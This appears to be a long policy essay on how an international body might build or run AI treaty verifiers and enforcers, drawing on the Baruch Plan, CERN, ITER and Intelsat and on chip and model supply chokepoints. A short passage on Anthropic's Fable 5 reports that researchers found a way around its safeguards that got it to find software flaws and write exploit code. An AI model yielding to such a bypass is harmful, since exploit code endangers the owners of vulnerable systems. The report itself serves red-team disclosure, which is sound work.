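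A neutral verifier would have a fair chance of avoiding attack. It would run behind the frontier, so it would not threaten anyone's survival, and the United States and China would both have agreed to it. If either attacked it, the other would have reason to respond. Without such backing, a small state has little means of deterring an attacker. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security, but such a strategy requires a state that can punish attackers.

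The danger of sabotage would rise when one party decided to cheat. Disabling the verifier for a few weeks could hide the start of a forbidden training run, and the victim might be unable to prove who was responsible. Nobody has officially identified the attackers of the UN in 2019 or of the Red Cross. The treaty could make such an attack less useful by sending human inspectors to both countries whenever the verifier failed, without waiting to establish the cause. Monitoring by national satellites would continue in the meantime.

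An enforcer at the frontier is the kind of project that states would want to disable, whoever builds it. It would have capabilities that could threaten a great power, and its neutral owner could not retaliate in kind. States have attacked weaker countries' projects before, as in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Prior consent would help only while it lasted, and a new government in Washington or Beijing might see the enforcer as a weapon its predecessor had been foolish to allow.

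Even an enforcer that only renewed permission for chips to run would be tempting to attack. If the chips stopped when their permission expired, one successful strike on the enforcer could shut down AI computing across the world, including in hospitals and armies, so governments would insist on a way to override the enforcer. If the chips kept running without permission, a state could escape enforcement by destroying the enforcer. Keeping several copies in different countries would make either attack harder, but each copy would give thieves another target.

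## Could an international organisation run the project?

An international organisation could share the cost of a frontier project among dozens of governments and hire from all their countries, which no small state can do. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed handing the technology to such a body. A State Department committee had first asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They recommended an Atomic Development Authority, whose international staff would mine the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs.

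### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces their argument. If countries may mine uranium for power stations but not for bombs, an inspector visiting a mine has to work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal whatever the owner's plans, so the inspector only has to find it. The Authority would therefore own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would run the reactors and separation plants that produced bomb material. Countries could still have research reactors and, in time, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

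The consultants also expected builders to make better inspectors. They thought an organisation that did its own research would attract much better scientists than one that only policed other people's. Its engineers would visit national laboratories as colleagues and might notice things that an outsider would miss. The Authority would even study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if somebody could make a bomb from a new material. Similarly, a treaty body that trained its own AI models might recognise a forbidden training run that an ordinary inspector would overlook.

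A monopoly would simplify inspection less for AI than for atomic energy. Under the 1946 plan, only the Authority would have had a lawful reason to own a separation plant. An AI data centre can train a forbidden model one month and run a commercial chatbot the next, so inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were being used for.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, so the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading them around the world. If one country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs. The seizing country would also need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. A government that seized a data centre running an enforcer, however, might be able to use it within hours. Other host countries could seize their copies too, but that would leave several governments with their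 own enforcers and no neutral one.

### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. Baruch agreed that the Authority had to be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, but demanded that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators.

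Baruch made other changes that suited the United States, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Private companies would do the mining and refining. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable, so Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Five days after the speech, the Soviet Union replied with a plan that put the American sacrifices first. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would set its own penalties for offenders.

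Neither side gave way over the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On December 31, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and the foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily want an agreement. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and were in no hurry to give it up. Even if the governments had trusted each other more, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side might have exposed secrets the other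 considered vital to its defence.

Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. The other countries could then respond as they liked, including by going to war.

Nobody ever hired an international staff to run the plants, so none of this shows that one would have run them badly. But the Authority would not have had to catch up with anyone, because the United States was to hand over its plants and, in stages, its knowledge. An AI project set up by treaty could also avoid having to catch up if Washington or Beijing gave it a frontier model, although the other government would then suspect that the model had been built to secretly serve the donor. Such a gift would also be harder to arrange today. The American government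 owned the technology in 1946, but AI belongs mostly to private companies, which governments would have to pay or compel.

### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

Governments have worked together to build advanced technology through CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France; and Intelsat, which ran the first commercial network of communications satellites.

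| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954, by European states | 2007, by the EU and six countries, including the US, China and Russia | 1964, by the US and mostly Western partners |
| Funding | Contributions based on national income | EU about 45%, the others about 9% each, mostly as finished parts | Members invested according to expected use and shared the revenue |
| Voting | One vote per state | Unanimity on the most important matters, otherwise weighted by contribution | Weighted by investment, with the US at 61% |
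| Speed | A world-leading accelerator within six years | Start planned for 2016, now expected in 2034 | First satellite in orbit within eight months |
| Result | Has the world's most powerful accelerator | Still under construction | Near-global coverage by 1969 |

CERN comes closest to a secretariat that builds things, because its own staff design and run the accelerators. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has a single vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has no more votes than the smallest member. The council decides on programmes and money, and leaves the engineering to the director-general and the staff.

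CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, was the most powerful accelerator in the world until an American one overtook it the following year. Physicists at Brookhaven, the laboratory that built the American machine, had helped CERN in 1952 by showing European visitors a better way to focus the beam. CERN's present machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took 14 years from approval to first beam. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories worked on it.

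ITER's members wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided up the manufacturing. Korean and European companies, for example, make different sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. When the first sections arrived, some edges did not fit well enough to weld, and engineers also found cracks in cooling pipes. The repairs took years. The members' own agencies order most of the parts, so ITER's director-general cannot simply dismiss a poor supplier. Congress also disrupted the project by withholding nearly all of the American contribution for 2008. The cost has grown from about €5 billion in 2006 to more than €20 billion. A single country might also have run late, because fusion is extremely difficult, but it would not have had to coordinate seven sets of suppliers.

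Intelsat was fast because it bought technology that already existed. Comsat, a company set up under an American law of 1962, held the American share and managed the whole system. It had ordered the first satellite from the American manufacturer Hughes before the members signed their agreement, so the eight months between the agreement and the launch make the organisation look faster than it was. The other members accepted American control partly because the United States had the satellites and rockets, and partly because the agreement was temporary. They had some protection, because important decisions needed the support of members with at least 12.5% of the votes in addition to Comsat's. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes on the board at 40% and later moved management to an international staff. By then the Soviet Union had set up a rival network, Intersputnik.

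Intelsat moved quickly because it had one manager and an experienced contractor, but this arrangement let the United States dominate it. CERN's history suggests that equal votes need not slow a project much if the governments vote on plans and budgets and let one team do the work. ITER's governments divide the work among themselves, which seems to have delayed the project more than their voting rules have. The drafters of an AI treaty would do better to give each government an equal vote than a piece of the model to build.

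### How AI differs

CERN could spend 14 years on a collider because nobody else was about to finish a better one. An AI project that finished even one year late would have an outdated model. Chatham House notes that AI has one advantage, because an organisation can add chips in stages, whereas a collider is of little use until the whole ring works. But adding chips in stages would not prevent delays if the organisation's council took six months to approve a budget.

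CERN also publishes its results, and its founding convention rules out military work, so its members can let one another's physicists see almost everything. A treaty builder would have to keep secrets from the governments that paid for it. If it built an enforcer, military value would be the reason for the project. ITER includes rival states, but fusion power stations are decades away and no member expects a military advantage from them.

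CERN has no commercial rivals in particle physics, but an AI organisation would compete for chips and staff with companies that have customers and are already far ahead. Chatham House expects a public laboratory focused on safety to depend on those companies for information about the strongest models, and worries that they might influence it. CERN's members pay a total of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. That would probably cover the cost of building models that trail the leading ones, but it equals only about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute.

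### An Intelsat for AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. Forethought calls the design tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have important parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China would then be more willing to join. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later.

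The project would have a monopoly on the largest training runs, which Forethought hopes would give its leaders time to slow down at dangerous moments. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and would have to accept checks that it could not automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

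Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing another 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no vote. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, including which company builds the AI, what values it has, when to deploy it, and whether a country is in good standing. No major decision could pass without American support, since everyone else together would hold only 48%.

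The limits on American power may be weaker than they look. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. According to Forethought's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not include this condition. Without it, companies could give the United States full control by buying shares.

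Forethought also proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country a switch to shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds. This would protect a stored copy much better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government that controlled the building could then try to take them from the machine's memory.

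Forethought's project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the system, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the company could otherwise afford. The engineers would be the same people who build frontier models now, which solves most of the problems of hiring and experience. But China would have little reason to regard the result as neutral. Forethought also considered a global project led by the United Nations and concluded that it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

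The arrangements would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. The members would have to replace them by 2045 or within five years of achieving AGI, whichever came first. Intelsat's other members gradually gained power over its telephone network, but a country that had controlled AGI for five years might have much less need to bargain.

### European and allied plans

Europe's best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed in 2024. The most detailed plans come from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. About €24.5 billion would pay for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, the equipment to connect them, and the buildings. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year, less than half of what Anthropic's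 average employee costs. The researchers calculated this in 2024 for a laboratory that would be competitive in 2026. By this August, Colossus 2 had cost about as much as the whole project would.

Juijn and colleagues advised Europe against trying to beat American companies by using the same method. They wanted the laboratory to pursue three to ten neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems whose behaviour engineers can guarantee mathematically. That might suit a treaty builder, which needs reliability more than breadth, but it would be a gamble because the research might not produce a working verifier in time for an agreement that needs one next year.

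*Building CERN for AI*, the 2025 sequel by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, proposes that a board of political representatives, one from each member state, make the major decisions, with votes partly weighted by investment. The board would appoint an executive director, who would choose the other directors and run the laboratory from day to day. Outside teams would do some of the research, but the laboratory's own staff would do the most sensitive work. Of the current designs, this one would have an international staff build the most.

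Even so, the proposed laboratory is not meant to be neutral. Petropoulos and colleagues considered a board of scientists or European officials and rejected it. They argue that AI is now so political that governments would seek influence covertly if the laboratory pretended to be neutral, so it is better to give them open control. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would also aim to strengthen Europe's economy and security, which a foreign government could reasonably see as taking sides.

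Europe has not built the laboratory yet. The European Commission has announced a smaller scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the laboratory's research hub. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos, who lead Cairne, a European network of AI researchers, accuse the Commission of using CERN's name for much weaker projects. They want a group of willing countries to go ahead without waiting for the Commission.

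In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes separate organisations for building frontier AI and for checking how countries regulate it. A partnership led by the United States, with its allies and private companies, would carry out frontier training runs at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project, gradually increase its funding, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would wait until the partnership's last phase. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated its own developers properly, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

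Belfield's case for a joint project assumes that frontier training will soon become too expensive for almost any company. Belfield expects runs of up to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, which would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case, and the modest training runs behind most of this year's Claude models suggest that better algorithms may already have weakened it. Companies can also raise more money than many people expected in 2024. Anthropic, for example, raised about $81 billion in its November share sale.

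### Inspect or build?

Chatham House suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may be a better model for AI than CERN. The IAEA opened in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. It does not own the world's reactors, and several of its members know far more than it does about making bombs. It relies on a legal right to enter declared sites, measure what is there and compare the result with the owner's records, which costs it only around €150 million a year. The body that monitors the nuclear test ban works similarly. It runs more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sends the data to all its members, who decide whether somebody has tested a bomb.

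An AI agency of this kind would need only a verifier to read declared records, so it could start work sooner than a frontier laboratory could. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the same lesson from 1946, arguing that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

Supporters of joint development can answer that inspectors who never build anything fall behind, as Oppenheimer's group warned. They can point to Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. But the inspectors' main problem in Iraq was that they had no right to search other sites, and running their own reactors would not have changed that. The warning has more force for AI, where training methods change every few months, but the agency could keep up without training a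 rival model if it hired people from the laboratories and tested the strongest models under the treaty.

Forethought's argument about time is harder to answer. Inspectors can show that companies are obeying a limit, but the companies will still race one another up to it. If a single project did all the frontier work, its leaders could stop for three months without a rival overtaking them. A treaty with a low enough limit would also slow the race, and governments could lower the limit in an emergency, but they would have to agree on the change while each feared that the other was cheating. Forethought lists abuse of concentrated power and slow, bureaucratic decisions among the drawbacks of a single project. Governments that cannot agree on a limit also seem unlikely to agree on who should run the project.

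An inspection agency therefore looks like the better use of an international body if governments want a verifier, but it could not supply a frontier enforcer. For that, governments would need a laboratory that led the world. CERN is the only one of these organisations whose staff have built a technology that its strongest members lacked. Britain, France and Germany have no collider to match CERN's because they chose to fund CERN's instead of building their own, and the United States and the Soviet Union never joined as full members. Intelsat relied on its strongest member's technology from the start, and the Atomic Development Authority would have done the same. No international staff has yet taken the lead in a fast-moving military technology while its most powerful members were still competing to stay ahead.

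## What hold do chip and model suppliers have over a builder?

Under the 1946 plan, the Atomic Development Authority would have owned uranium mines as well as reactors. A body that builds an AI system today has no such control over its supplies. It must buy or rent chips from a few companies, install the updates those companies send, and perhaps use AI agents from the laboratories it inspects. Some of these supplies are chokepoints, meaning so few companies can provide them that whoever controls those companies can cut off a buyer.

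### Who supplies what

Most AI chips outside China have American designs. Nvidia sells the most, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that shine extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, according to Chatham House. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes its light sources in San Diego. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

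The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how soon a builder would notice if a supply stopped.

| Supply | Main companies | Governments that can stop it | When a builder would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | US | At its next order |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan, US | At its next order |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, US | After a year or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | Within months |
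| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | US | The same day |
| Closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | US | The same day |
| Chip software updates | Nvidia and other designers | US | Over months or years |

The United States appears in every row because its export law applies to American technology abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan counts as an American export if it was made with American software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip is. For AI chips, the rule covers deliveries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States can therefore stop a shipment going directly from Taipei to Zurich.

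A builder that owned its chips could keep working for a long time after such a cut-off. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 148 interruptions from faulty processors in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, losses would be about 6% a year, so a verifier with 4,000 chips could cover a year's losses with about 240 spares. Without updates, its chips would still run, but known security flaws would go unfixed and new AI software would gradually stop supporting them. A cut-off would hurt an enforcer at the frontier much sooner, because it has to keep adding chips.

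### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few governments hold so much of this power. Newcomers to an economic network gain most by connecting to whatever everyone else already uses, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny its rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Some countries that host hubs cannot use them this way because they lack suitable laws and agencies.

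One of their main examples is SWIFT, a company that carries payment messages between banks. Being based in Belgium, a small European country, did not protect it from American pressure. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from Washington and a new European law. It suspended several of them again in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions, although European governments opposed those sanctions.

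Washington could use both effects against an enforcer under construction. It could withhold the chips before the enforcer could act, and it could learn from orders and export paperwork how large the enforcer would be, where its computers would stand and roughly when they would be ready. If the builder rented computing from an American company, American authorities could also use the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, to demand data the company stored abroad. Beijing has no comparable view of the project, and it would have to accept an enforcer whose construction its rival could monitor and halt.

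### American rules on chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Switzerland was in the middle group, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Ireland is also neutral but was in the first group, so neutrality alone did not explain Switzerland's place.

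The cap would have allowed a verifier but not a frontier enforcer. A follower's programme would need two to five times the capacity of Alps, or roughly 21,000 to 54,000 chips. The upper figure exceeds Switzerland's allowance. A government could have doubled its cap by agreeing to align its export controls with American ones, but a Swiss government that did so would have found it harder to persuade Beijing that it was neutral.

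Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. Switzerland lost no chips, but it had spent four months not knowing how many it could buy.

The present rules took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Buyers need a licence in several groups of countries, including China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau also added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because chips might be diverted from there. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence in those five countries if they meet the reporting requirements. A Singaporean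 builder would therefore find it easier to rent chips in a nearby American data centre than to buy its own.

Switzerland isn't on any of these lists, but the Commerce Secretary can add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. An addition could come quickly. The Bureau filed the November rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect, and is taking comments afterwards.

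Another part of the rule would cause problems even for a Swiss builder. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses these chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. In under six weeks, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

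If the builder let an American and a Chinese laboratory each use 1,000 of its chips to test the verifier, it would need the US government's permission only for the Chinese laboratory's use. This would be true even if the builder had owned the chips for years, because the rule also covers changes of use after delivery. The builder could not avoid the requirement by having a Chinese company's Swiss subsidiary buy the chips for the Chinese laboratory. Guidance from May confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains.

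In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened American policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Washington now reviews these sales case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. Leicht thinks the United States might even sell chips to China while refusing them to its allies, because China would develop its own chips faster if it couldn't buy American ones, whereas most allies have no chip industry that could replace Nvidia.

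### What G42 gave up

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. It used equipment from China's Huawei and had investments in China, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

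In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies signed an agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to both governments. G42 did not get permission to buy chips in large numbers until November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The approval came almost two years after Xiao's announcement and covered about 1% of the chips Leicht thinks a frontier project would need.

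Chatham House presents the UAE as a country that chose to align with the United States from a position of strength and got a good deal, with large investments and access to advanced models. It also warns that a junior partner has few options if the great power's priorities change, and that alignment shuts a country out of technology controlled by the other side. These terms were reasonable for a company that wanted to sell AI services. A treaty builder that accepted them would lose Beijing's trust before it trained anything, and it might accept them without a formal order from Washington, to improve its chances of getting a licence.

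### Location checks

Congress may soon require a way to check where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could choose among data centre inspections, written statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports.

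The signals would limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Zurich in less than about 90 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because network traffic can also cause delays.

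The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

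The bill is not yet law, but negotiators are discussing it as part of the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the defence bill's final text in December. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, compared the original Chip Security Act with the version that a House committee passed in March. He found that the deadline for basic checks had grown from 180 days after enactment to a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

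A location check is much less dangerous to a builder than a remote off switch. Reuters reported that Foster originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that avoided such kill switches and postponed decisions on slowing chips remotely. Even so, the checks would give the US government a regular count of the builder's chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that foreign governments might stop buying American chips if they came with tracking.

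Rehman points out that the same records, a register of every exported chip, would be useful for verification later. A treaty's neutral verifier could use the register to look for missing chips, but it would have to trust American records, which would list American exports but not the chips that China makes for itself. An enforcer that renewed chips' permission to run would depend even more on their designer. Nvidia would build in the lock, and an American government that wanted to escape enforcement could order Nvidia to supply a way around it.

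### Nineteen days without Fable

A builder could lose its AI agents quickly, as a US order to Anthropic shows. The Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's best models. Anthropic received the order on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), three days after it released the models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

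The dispute was over a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. It led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. No foreign country's conduct was at issue, and Leicht writes that Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

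The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, while the controls were in place, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but foreign partners had to wait. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, set up teams for shared government priorities, and set aside computing power for government testing and research.

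Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only that the model was now secure enough. But a Chinese official who learned that Fable had written part of a verifier's code would have reason to ask whether he meant more than that.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also warns companies to look for indirect connections, since a tool from one supplier may send requests to another supplier's model. Switching to another American laboratory might not have helped for long, because, according to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

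The November chip rule removed the export category for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created. It is unclear whether this would prevent a similar order, because Anthropic said only that the government cited national security authorities. A builder that had planned for an interruption could have switched to an open-weight model for 19 days with little disruption. It would be much worse off if the interruption came during an investigation of an American company, or if nobody knew when it would end.

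### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and President Trump had authorised sanctions on officials involved in such cases. American companies risked penalties for providing Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

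In June, Smith disputed the wider claim that Microsoft had cut off the court, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as an institution. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but said it had been in contact with the court throughout. It is unclear from the public record who decided to disconnect him. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

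A government could use sanctions of this kind to put pressure on a treaty secretariat without leaving the treaty. If a chief inspector accused an American laboratory of an illegal training run, Washington could sanction the inspector alone. The secretariat's suppliers would then have to decide whether letting the inspector sign in to the verifier counted as a forbidden service. Their lawyers might choose the safest answer for the company, so the inspector could lose access even if nobody in Washington had asked for that.

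A builder can replace office software because good alternatives exist, but the alternatives to leading AI chips and closed models are worse or come from another great power.

### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which countries in the chip supply chain use their control over essential supplies to protect a joint frontier project. If the US government blocked chip sales to the project, its members would withhold supplies that American AI companies need, such as raw materials and ASML's machines. If South Korea joined, they could also withhold memory chips.

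The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia. The company likes having many customers, and it would suffer badly if TSMC and the memory makers could not get what they need. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby Washington to let it keep selling to the project. The members would ask only that the United States let sales continue. Leicht also expects the Americans to believe they are far ahead, and to tolerate a project they don't take seriously rather than risk their own chip supply.

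That last assumption weakens as the project succeeds. Leicht admits that American intelligence agencies might press for an end to chip sales once the project looked dangerous. An enforcer would look dangerous earlier than a commercial model, because its purpose is to be able to act against the United States.

Washington's threat would also take effect sooner, because it can block a delivery within days. If ASML stopped shipping new machines, TSMC could keep making chips on the ones it has, and output would suffer only as those machines needed parts and repairs or as TSMC tried to expand. The Netherlands would also be denying machines to Taiwan, which depends on American weapons for its defence. And ASML cannot build the machines without its light sources from San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping production.

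The members might split up before either side gave in. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom would reliably join, because of their security ties to Washington. The United States could offer data centres and an exemption from export controls to any member that left. Leicht suggests that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, but still calls the shield "a highly risky bet". It would use up leverage that the countries could otherwise use to get access to American models.

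Switzerland could contribute to an alliance that threatens Washington, since the Swiss company VAT is the leading maker of vacuum valves for chip factories. But a country that joined would no longer look neutral to the United States, one of the two powers it had to satisfy. Such an alliance suits a coalition that has already given up on American goodwill. A verifier set up by treaty would start with American consent and need far fewer chips, so it might do better to buy several years' supply before anyone had a reason to object.

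### Would Chinese chips help?

Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, which manufactures them, has to use older equipment because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run models. Huawei has released better chips since then. A verifier based on a downloaded model would use chips much more for running the model than for training it, so Ascend chips might be good enough.

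A builder that used Huawei's Ascend chips would still be subject to American law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies using the chips anywhere in the world risked breaking its export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission to make them. A Swiss builder that ignored the warning could lose access to Nvidia's chips.

China also uses its own chokepoints. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, a rule much like the American one on foreign-made chips. China suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with the United States. Still, a builder that relied on Huawei could expect similar restrictions if its verifier accused a Chinese laboratory.

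The American and Chinese governments would also each distrust a verifier that ran on the other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained features for tracking them or shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied it. American officials would ask the same about Huawei's chips, and neither government could confirm the answer by looking at a finished processor.

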